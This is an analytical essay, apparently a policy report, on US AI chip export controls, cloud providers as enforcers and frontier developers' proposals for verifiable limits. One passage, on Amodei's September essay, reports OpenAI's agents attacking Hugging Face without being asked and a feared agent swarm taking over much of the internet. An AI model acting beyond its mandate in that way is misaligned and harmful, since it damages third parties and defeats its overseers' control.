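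If Foster is right, Nvidia let its trade association raise doubts in public that its engineers did not share. His account would matter most as evidence about Nvidia's candour, because the demonstration and Nvidia's own software independently support the case that some form of tracking is feasible. There would be less uncertainty about what Nvidia said if Congress had asked it to answer the technical question on the record in 2025.

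### Lobbying over China sales

Nvidia's best-documented lobbying concerned a different bill, the GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren. According to Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips*, the bill would have required chipmakers seeking an export licence to certify that they had offered the chips to American buyers first, had no backlog of American orders, and were not giving foreign customers better terms. The Senate included it in the annual defence bill that it passed in October 2025.

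The defence bill is useful to sponsors because Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so measures attached to it usually become law. But the House and Senate first negotiate a common text, and companies and the White House press for final changes at that stage. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with the White House's support, that got the GAIN AI Act removed from the bill. Weeks later the administration allowed sales to China of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, in return for 25% of the revenue.

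Banks confronted Huang about the GAIN AI Act at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, saying that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it. The $5 million seems to be Nvidia's whole lobbying budget, only part of which can have gone on one bill. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* found that Nvidia spent nearly $5 million on all federal lobbying in 2025, up from $90,000 in 2022, and increased its lobbyists from four to 34.

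CBS also reported that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped run a campaign of nearly $10.5 million through the Semiconductor Industry Association to preserve the industry's sales to China. The association spent a record $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025. Together with Nvidia's own spending, that comes to about $6.8 million, so the $10.5 million presumably includes other years or other kinds of spending. Because the campaign was about sales to China, its cost doesn't show how much the industry spent opposing tracking.

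In the CBS report, an unnamed former official of the association said that Teter had come to dominate it and that colleagues complained it merely echoed Nvidia. The official also said Nvidia had vetoed a sentence acknowledging the government's national security concerns. Nvidia replied that Teter engages respectfully on important issues, and the association did not comment. If the former official is right, the association's doubts about tracking may not have been independent of Nvidia's interests, and legislators who heard from both may have heard only Nvidia's position.

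In 2026 Banks replaced the GAIN AI Act with the AI Overwatch Act, which treats chip exports somewhat like arms sales. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), the House version would require a licence to export chips above one level of computing power, ban exports of chips above a higher level to countries of concern, and let Congress block a licence by joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, although David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, opposed it.

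In September the companies tried to repeat their success. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*, citing Politico, reported that Nvidia and AMD wanted the administration to get Congress to remove the AI Overwatch provisions from the defence bill. They sought only changes to the Chip Security Act, which suggests that they objected less to tracking than to limits on what they could legally sell.

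### The defence bill of 2026

The Senate's version of the bill had included both measures since July, along with the Match Act, which would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The House passed its own version that month without comparable provisions, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The chipmakers therefore had another chance to get the measures dropped in the final negotiations.

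Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence reportedly suspected of spying for China, an allegation that Beijing rejects. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. Foster said the scandal had increased support for verifying the location of chips, and sponsors from both parties used it to demand that the final bill include the three measures.

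The scandal was probably not the only cause. Democrats had just won control of both chambers from January, so Republicans had a reason to settle the terms before losing their majority. The Chip Security Act had also won its committee vote without opposition eight months earlier. But the GAIN AI Act had been popular too, and private lobbying had defeated it in the final negotiations. The scandal probably mattered most at that stage, because it made it politically risky for legislators to be seen doing Nvidia a favour.

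Nvidia had already begun to make concessions. By early November it reportedly required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official partners, which brings preferred access to its chips. On 30 November, the day before Huang's closed-door testimony, it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software would let Nvidia verify the identity and location of chips during audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia also promised physical checks at customers' sites and a new chief compliance officer.

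Nvidia announced no timetable and no penalties for customers who refuse. It said that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips, but Megaspeed alone would have bought 115,000 if its $4.6 billion of purchases averaged $40,000 a chip. The requirement covers only neoclouds, so a distributor or an ordinary company that buys chips and sends them on might escape it.

The concession did not stop the legislation. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that negotiators needed to put all three measures in the final defence bill. Eastland's sources said the measures had changed little, and she reported that the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The wording suggests that companies could still avoid pings. As of 4 December Congress had not released the final text, and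 the bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, argued in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Donald Trump would have to sign almost anything in that bill because he wanted its military spending.

### Why Nvidia resisted and then gave way

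Security concerns explain only part of Nvidia's resistance. They are a good reason to oppose kill switches, a view the company seems to hold consistently, but a poor reason to oppose pings. Nvidia's decision to collect location data through its own cloud service suggests that it considers the risk manageable. The service could become a target, since it would record the locations of much of the world's AI hardware.

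Fear of losing foreign customers explains more. A buyer in the Gulf or Southeast Asia might reasonably dislike a chip that reports to Washington, and Huawei, the leading Chinese alternative, would have every reason to point this out. In July 2026 China denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). But if a competitor's chips carried no tracking, Nvidia should have feared its own mandate about as much as the government's. It went ahead anyway, which suggests that it had exaggerated the danger or that by November the political danger at home was greater. Nvidia could also take the risk because Huawei's chips remain well behind and neoclouds depend on Nvidia for supply.

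Protecting sales to China is the best-supported explanation for Nvidia's lobbying against the GAIN AI and AI Overwatch acts, but it explains the company's opposition to tracking less well, because location verification does not restrict any legal sale. Nvidia is paid for a chip even if the buyer later smuggles it, so stricter checks might reduce its orders, but there is no direct evidence that this influenced the company. Verified chips might have helped Nvidia argue for wider exports, and a company thinking only of legal sales might have supported the Chip Security Act in exchange for looser limits elsewhere.

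Nvidia's decision of 30 November looks like an attempt to forestall legislation, since the company announced it the day before the hearings but could have done the same thing at any time in the previous 18 months. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* said it might ease some legislators' concerns. If Nvidia meant to stop the bill, it failed within three days.

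Nvidia may still influence how the law works. Under the June amendment, the Commerce Department would have a year to write the detailed rules, would consult the industry, and would have to use techniques that were feasible when the law was enacted. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is an obvious candidate because it is already running. If the department adopts it, Nvidia will profit from the chip sales and also operate the system that checks where the chips went. American officials may accept that, since they can audit Nvidia and prosecute it. A foreign government that relied on the same system to verify a treaty could do neither, and would want servers and records that Nvidia does not control.

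## Cloud providers' proposals to enforce AI rules through their own infrastructure

Location tracking can show that an exported chip is still in Malaysia, but not whether a Chinese company is renting it. The data centre's owner usually knows, because it bills the customer. Officials have therefore repeatedly tried to make cloud providers enforce AI rules on their customers, and the largest providers have sometimes volunteered to do so. Several of the schemes would also have brought those providers business.

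### What a provider can see

A provider that rents out AI chips has each customer's contract and payment details, and for billing it already records how many chips the customer used and for how long. It can also end a customer's access within minutes, while nobody can cut off access to a smuggled chip that quickly.

A cloud provider can learn a little about a customer's work without opening its files, because power meters and network equipment record patterns in how the chips are used. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy and exchanging data for weeks, while the load on chips that answer users' questions tends to rise and fall with users' daily activity. These patterns are only suggestive, because a scientific simulation can also run for weeks and a customer that expects scrutiny could vary its load on purpose.

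Without inspecting a customer's workload, a cloud provider cannot tell what model the customer is training, on what data, or whether the model is dangerous. It may not know who it is really serving, since a shell company can sign the contract and a genuine company can resell its capacity or train a model for somebody else. It also cannot see how many chips the customer rents from competitors. The provider could inspect the workload, but customers upload their code and model weights on the understanding that it will not read them.

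### From licensed data centres to trusted providers

Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (May 2023) proposed that governments license both the developers of highly capable models and the data centres that run them. It borrowed "know your customer" rules from banking, where banks check clients' identities to catch money launderers, and added a duty for developers to "know the cloud" that hosts their models. This duty is a reasonable safety measure, because stolen model weights are dangerous. It would also have steered developers towards licensed clouds, and Microsoft, then OpenAI's main cloud provider and largest investor, would have found it easier than most companies to get a licence.

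The government began by requiring reports on foreign use of American cloud services, in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules that would have required providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyber attacks. President Trump repealed the order in January 2025 (Caixin Global, 2026), before the department had finished the rules.

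In October 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried a form of certification by opening its "validated end-user" programme to data centres abroad. An operator that met strict physical security and cybersecurity standards could receive American chips under one general authorisation, so its suppliers no longer needed a licence for each order, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

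The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended this bargain to most of the world. It sorted countries into three tiers, limited chip exports to the middle tier, and gave companies and countries access to large clusters of chips if they accepted security measures. The consultancy SemiAnalysis (2025) thought the rule arguably made exports easier for the trusted American giants Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Its headline referred to Microsoft's "regulatory capture" and the "tears" of Oracle, a smaller competitor that had attacked the rule.

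In February 2025, however, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained that the rule capped exports to "strategically vital markets" and could push those countries towards Chinese suppliers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, made a similar point hours later (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). Smith's complaint seems odd if Microsoft had captured the rule, but it was about the country limits and had little bearing on the trusted status, which Microsoft could have wanted to keep. A trusted provider still loses sales if its customers' countries cannot get enough chips.

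In May 2025, when most of the duties were due to begin, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Later that year Amazon and Microsoft, which had opposed a rule limiting where they could build, supported the GAIN AI Act. The bill would have given American buyers priority for chips and limited whom Nvidia could supply, and Nvidia helped to defeat it. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* reported that Anthropic also backed the bill, while Meta and Google did not comment. investingLive (2025) adds that supporters favoured a clause letting "trusted entities" export chips without a government licence, which would have made it easier for the large cloud providers to equip their data centres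 abroad.

### Renting what China cannot buy

Chinese companies can still rent chips that they are not allowed to buy, because BIS does not regard cloud services as exports, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the power to require licences for remote use. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. A similar bill passed the House in 2024 but died in the Senate.

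The *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026) covers any "foreign person" whose use of a controlled item could, in the commerce secretary's judgement, seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. That is broader than the description given to the House by Representative Michael Baumgartner, a co-sponsor, who said the bill dealt with users from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The bill also covers access that results from negligence, which would give providers a reason to check customers who had done nothing suspicious. Criminal penalties would still require the same guilty state of mind as they do now. A future secretary could use the bill's broad power against customers in friendly countries, which ought to worry American cloud providers more than losing Chinese customers.

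The technology industry expected higher compliance costs and privacy complaints, according to Caixin's summary. Nvidia said in July 2026 that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business", The Standard reported. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* cites a report that Nvidia was among the strongest lobbyists against limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl, quotes Amazon as saying only that it complies with applicable American law.

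By mid-November the Senate had still not passed the bill. But some of the same restrictions may become law through the defence bill, because the Senate's version included the AI Overwatch Act, to which the White House had added provisions on overseas data centres.

In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar proposed a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*). Providers presumably want legal cover because contracts and privacy law discourage them from giving customers' records to the government. But if reporting is voluntary, a provider that reports nothing may have found no misuse or may not have looked for it.

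### The rule of November 2026

BIS acted before the Senate did. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), regulates the chips because the bureau lacked clear authority over their rental. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. If the data centre takes on such a customer later, BIS treats this as a new transfer of the chips, and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in the original sale.

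The supplier has to find out who the data centre's customers are. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects the supplier to keep records of the centre's customer checks, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of the customers. If the centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use (Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*, 2026). A German data centre that has never had a Chinese customer may therefore have to give a chip or server supplier enough information about its customers before it can buy more chips.

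The law firm Katten (2026) notes in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* that the rule also applies when a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a Chinese company. Because billing records would not show this, Katten advises operators to get statements from customers about what they will use the chips for, and to include rights to audit, suspend and terminate in their contracts. Operators that followed this advice would gain some of an inspector's powers.

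An exemption for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which products or videos to show people, creates a similar problem. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify, but the same chips can run both kinds, so a provider has to inspect what the customer is running or trust the customer's description of it. Katten also noticed that another part of the rule gives operators of recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence, which seems to contradict the exemption.

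Other data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until about 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. In May 2026 BIS had told "bona fide" operators that they could continue their ongoing activities if they otherwise followed the rules (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's new claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, and says industry had not generally expected some of the changes. That fits with the official announcement, BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology (2026), which credits the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, so the companies' usual contacts at the Commerce Department may have had less influence than normal.

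The rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule and, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), abolished the special authorisation for data centres. Trust now depends more on a company's nationality. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. This favours Microsoft and Amazon over a Singaporean competitor but not over a small American host, so it protects large firms less than the earlier schemes would have.

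In return for the exemption, the exporter has to send BIS monthly reports naming the parties, destination, chip type and quantity. A treaty inspectorate would want much the same information for its baseline.

### How much the checks would catch

The licence threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' computing speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Running all month, 750 chips provide 540,000 chip-hours. The forbidden training run in the earlier invented example of compute accounting needed 2 million chip-hours, so a customer just under the threshold could finish it in less than four months.

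Splitting the work among hosts would be faster. If the customer rented 700 chips from each of four unrelated hosts, it would have 2,800 chips and could complete the run in a month. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres that share resources and workloads, and connecting the four clusters might make them count as linked. But each host would see only an ordinary client with 700 chips, and only a government that received records from all four could detect the split. For now, this approach is limited because training across distant sites is slower and more difficult than training in one place.

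Nvidia's own customer rule is looser than the government's. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reported in November that the company would no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. Under this rule, a host with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,000 of them to a single Chinese company, more than five times the government's threshold. The rule also adds little, since BIS says that its earlier rules already required a licence where a restricted company was the main user of a data centre's capacity.

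Controls in a few countries may also just move the business to others. The American government accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of using Nvidia chips through data centres in East Asia, and the company reportedly also sought access in Europe. The threshold for data centres therefore applies worldwide, but it relies on customer checks by hosts that BIS has never visited.

### Products sold as proof

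Cloud providers already sell some services that a verifier might use. Microsoft and Google rent out chips with confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data encrypted so that even the provider's staff cannot read it. Before the customer sends anything, the chip computes a short code from the software loaded on it and signs the code with a key that the manufacturer installed. The customer compares the code with the one it expected.

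Inspectors could use the same signature to confirm that a particular machine was running a program they had already examined, such as one that answers users' questions but cannot train a model. They could do this without seeing the questions or the model weights. However, they would learn nothing about machines that took no part, and they would have to trust the manufacturer's key, which in practice would often mean trusting Nvidia.

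In ordinary commercial use, confidential computing makes it harder for a provider to enforce rules, because it hides the work that the provider would need to check. It helps a verifier only if customers agree, or the law requires them, to pass on the signed codes.

Microsoft and Amazon also offer European customers "sovereign" clouds, which keep data within Europe and restrict who may operate the machines. Part of their appeal is protection from demands by American authorities. A European government could inspect such a site under its own law, so these clouds would suit a treaty that relied on national inspectors. But customers' interest in them suggests that even allies hesitate to depend on an American company's promises.

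### The provider as inspector and seller

A cloud provider that enforced AI rules would be judging companies that it profits from, competes with or partly owns. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Google also trains its own frontier models while renting chips to Anthropic. If Google had to decide whether one of Anthropic's training runs looked suspicious, Anthropic could reasonably fear revealing information to a competitor, and everyone else could fear that Google would be lenient with a company it has invested in.

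Small hosts are probably the most tempted to overlook a bad customer. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a customer with 750 of them pays about $13 million a year. Microsoft would hardly notice the loss, but a host with annual sales of $50 million would lose about a quarter of its revenue. Large clouds also have more compliance staff and more reputation at risk, so there is a case for trusting them more than an unknown reseller. Regulators who accept that argument would have a reason to favour the companies that already dominate the market.

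A legal duty with penalties would reduce the temptation, and the November rule threatens operators with the loss of future chips. But the rule also makes refusing a doubtful customer the safe choice. A provider has little to gain from defending a legitimate start-up with an unclear Chinese shareholder, and if every large provider refuses it, the start-up may have nobody to appeal to.

### Whether existing records would be enough

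Supporters of enforcement through cloud providers can reply that a new inspectorate would be slower, more expensive and more intrusive. Providers already collect the records, and nobody has to enter a customer's premises or read its code.

For ordinary commercial customers, billing records are also more trustworthy than most company declarations. The provider wants to charge for every hour, and the customer will object to paying for hours it did not use, so neither would quietly accept a false total. An official who obtained both sides' accounts could compare them.

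The argument is weaker for frontier developers. When Google trains a model in its own data centres, there is no outside customer to dispute the bill. When a developer rents from one of its investors, the provider has a stake in the developer's success. These training runs matter most for an AI treaty, and the provider's records of them are just another declaration by an interested party.

Microsoft's work for the Pentagon shows that a cloud provider's account of its own operations can leave out important facts. *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) reports that for nearly a decade Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The company devised a system of "digital escorts" to get around a requirement that people who handled sensitive data be American citizens or permanent residents.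 Top Pentagon officials said they did not know about the programme until the journalists exposed it. The case concerned maintenance staff, so it is not evidence of how well Microsoft checks its customers. But the Pentagon missed a fact that mattered greatly to it, even though it had far more leverage over Microsoft than an international inspectorate would have.

Government examiners check how well banks know their customers, so the banking comparison does not support doing without inspectors either. Cloud records could make an AI inspectorate smaller, because its staff could look for discrepancies instead of watching every machine. They would need some evidence from sources other than the provider. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, and customs officers and electricity companies hold records of both.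 An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them at full load need 7 megawatts before cooling. If a provider reported that they were all busy while the site drew 3 megawatts, the difference would need an explanation.

### Whether a rival government would believe the records

China would have strong reasons to reject an American cloud provider's word as proof that American developers were obeying a treaty. American courts and agencies can order the provider to hand over data and keep quiet about it. The large cloud providers also work for the American military. And Washington now uses customer checks mainly to deny computing power to Chinese companies, so Beijing could expect any records it supplied under a treaty to be used the same way.

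The November rule uses a company's nationality to judge whether to trust it. Data centres that withhold customer information are presumed guilty, while companies headquartered in the United States have an exemption in the five countries that BIS considers risky. By the same reasoning, a Chinese official could distrust Microsoft because it is American.

A provider could give the foreign verifier a digital fingerprint of its usage log every day without revealing the log itself. If the provider later changed a line, the fingerprint would no longer match, so the verifier could request selected entries months afterwards and know that nobody had rewritten them. A provider could still enter false information at the outset, so inspectors would need to visit sites, count chips and choose for themselves which entries to test.

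Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent for combining a company's own records with independent checks, since plant operators keep the accounts and inspectors take their own measurements. The IAEA refused to leave most of the checking to Euratom, even though Euratom was an official body representing several governments. A rival state would presumably demand more independent checking of a private company under American law.

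American providers would also have little to report about China because, according to Introl, Amazon and Microsoft offer cloud services there only through local partners and Google has no cloud business there. Evidence about Chinese training runs would have to come from companies such as Alibaba, and Washington would be no more willing to trust their reports.

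## What frontier developers say about international limits and outside inspectors

A Chinese official who distrusts Amazon's billing records might ask to inspect American developers directly. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an international agency that could carry out such inspections. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both called for limits on the most capable models, but they offered access mainly to American regulators or to private assessors the companies would choose.

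### OpenAI's proposal of 2023

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's founders, published *Governance of Superintelligence* in May 2023. They expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in most fields. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They thought that tracking computing power and energy use would help, and raised the idea of a yearly limit on the growth of frontier capability.

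The plan would have bound foreign rivals as well as American ones, since every project above the threshold would have faced the same inspectors. It also would have required little of OpenAI at the time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, the three founders warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar", so the agency would have left alone the products OpenAI was selling. They gave no date and no figure for the threshold. OpenAI was therefore offering to admit inspectors to systems that nobody had built, whereas the chemical manufacturers had offered access to plants already running.

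### Anthropic's order of priorities

Dario Amodei was more doubtful that China would agree to anything. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* reported that he told an interviewer in February 2025 that he wanted export controls to preserve a two-year American lead, part of which developers could use for safety. He feared that if the two countries were level, neither would be able to slow down. He didn't rule out an agreement, but he had seen little Chinese interest in one. The arguments about danger worried him, but he didn't think they were strong enough to make two competing superpowers stop.

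By June 2026 Amodei considered the danger clear enough to justify binding domestic rules. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four risks: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The testers could be government staff or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Officials could block a model's release, subject to protections against political favouritism.

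Amodei added that the strongest AI systems might one day resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules. He thought it was too early to design those rules.

### The open letter and the September essay

At the end of July, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Both companies endorsed it. A staff letter doesn't oblige any company to do anything, so this one may matter more as a sign of how many insiders would talk to an inspector.

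Amodei borrowed the letter's phrase for his essay of September 2026. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

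His embedded evaluators would check that companies keep their promises, report incidents, and help assess alignment (whether a model's goals match its makers' intentions) during and after training. According to a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. Most treaty designers expect foreign inspectors to have less access than this. But the evaluators would compare each company with its own promises, so a company that had promised little would pass easily. They could not verify a limit on the pace of development until somebody had set one.

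Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators before any rival had agreed to, and Altman quickly said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei wanted companies in democratic countries to agree voluntarily on common standards to limit the pace of AI development while legislators worked on a law.

In the third step of Amodei's plan, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". He did not propose an inspectorate for this step. He wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, guard against the theft of models, and stop Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones. He said that pacing could preserve the United States' lead.

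To Beijing, a plan that slows everyone and keeps the present order looks like a request to stay second. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any such deal and argues that Washington would have to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Donald Trump also rejected it, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to a Singapore newspaper, Falcucci objects to the essay's descriptions of China as a "grave danger" and "militarily existential" because they would make it harder for any government to hold talks with Beijing.

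Amodei mentioned the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the Cold War as a precedent. The superpowers agreed there to limits on missiles that each could count with its own satellites, so neither had to admit the other's inspectors. The parties to an AI agreement could not verify it with satellites in the same way.

Amodei hoped for something more modest from the summit between Trump and Xi later that month, an agreement to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons. He thought a joint speed limit would be "very difficult" because of AI's military value, according to an unnamed press report quoted in *Silly* (2026), a post on the blog A Plebe's Site. The blogger calls even the bioweapons agreement suicidal, because nobody could detect a violation in time. The objection is fair if the agreement is only a promise, which would add little to the Biological Weapons Convention. Amodei later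 applauded the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could be useful in a crisis, but it does not let either side inspect the other's companies.

### Part 2 and the delayed training run

Amodei published the second part on 30 November. It outlines a federal law with five elements, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes. Companies would assess risks before each training run and before using a model internally, and would report serious incidents publicly. A government agency or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could forbid a release. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A much more powerful new model could not help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, a period the agency could extend. The agency would also set capability levels beyond which companies could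 not train or deploy a model without suitable safeguards.

The June proposal concentrated on releases, while the November proposal extends to unreleased models. This makes sense if the main danger is AI that builds better AI, because that work happens before customers see the result.

To check compliance with the waiting period, a verifier would have to know which model did which research on which day. Counting chips would not reveal this, since the same chips run the permitted model and the forbidden one. The verifier would need the company's internal records or a workplace near the people who use the models. A Chinese verifier would find it very hard to get either.

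Amodei considered two forms for the last element. The law could limit the compute a company uses to increase capabilities, or it could set the capability levels, and he prefers the latter. A compute limit would suit a treaty better because inspectors can count chips and hours, though they would still have to separate capability research from safety research. Checking capability levels requires somebody to examine the model itself. His preference is reasonable for a domestic regulator, since a model can improve greatly without more compute, but it would make the rule harder to extend to foreign governments.

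Anthropic also took some steps alone. It postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, for its next frontier model from November to at least January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if security and alignment had not improved enough. The company held back general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. It also barred any new model that advances the frontier from capability research for 14 days. Dozens of engineers moved to safety and security teams, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller research runs continued, which Amodei admitted would make up for some of the lost time.

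Amodei calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. A well-verified treaty could address only the first of these reasons. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and presumes that he would not. If that is right, Anthropic might support a treaty that slowed development but oppose one that stopped it, however good the inspections were.

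### OpenAI's limits and the missing checker

Later that day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first test would be monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

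According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards, and that pausing the training and evaluation of its strongest models in September had come at a "real competitive cost". That is a good case for verification, but Constantin noticed that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to labs that broke it. Three years earlier, the same two men had named an inspector and listed its powers.

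Altman still supported international rules in September, when he told the United Nations Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. But governments can adopt shared standards without anyone checking compliance across borders.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

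A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token in a test text, the tester records the probability the model gave to the correct token, takes the natural logarithm and drops the minus sign. The average of these values is the log-perplexity. If a model gave the correct token a probability of 50% in one place and 25% in another, the values would be 0.69 and 1.39, and their average 1.04. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of 2.8, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

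On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. The company expects further leaps between 0.70 and 0.68. If these scores are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76, and the next leap should come at about 50%.

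Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until monitoring improves. He did not suggest a figure for the first limit or a date.

These scores show competitors where OpenAI stands, as he acknowledged, and roughly how much a model must improve before particular abilities emerge. They do not reveal how much compute or what data OpenAI used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says METR has confirmed that sharing the scores puts the company at a real disadvantage. He also quotes a METR employee who is unsure that perplexity is the right measure for pacing but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently.

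Nobody outside OpenAI can currently check the scores, because the test texts come from the company's internal code and a verifier would need both the model and the code. OpenAI could share the code with other developers, but they could then train their models to score well on it without making them more capable. If each developer uses its own texts, the scores are not comparable, because some texts are easier to predict than others. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief made this objection and that Google DeepMind researchers pointed out that a low score does not prove accuracy.

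Pachocki himself listed four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure, quoted in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Developers use different test data. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, so a tiny improvement near it could mean a large jump in ability. And training a model to reason at length before answering makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. The last weakness is the most serious for a treaty, because a developer at the limit could keep improving its model this way without breaking the rules.

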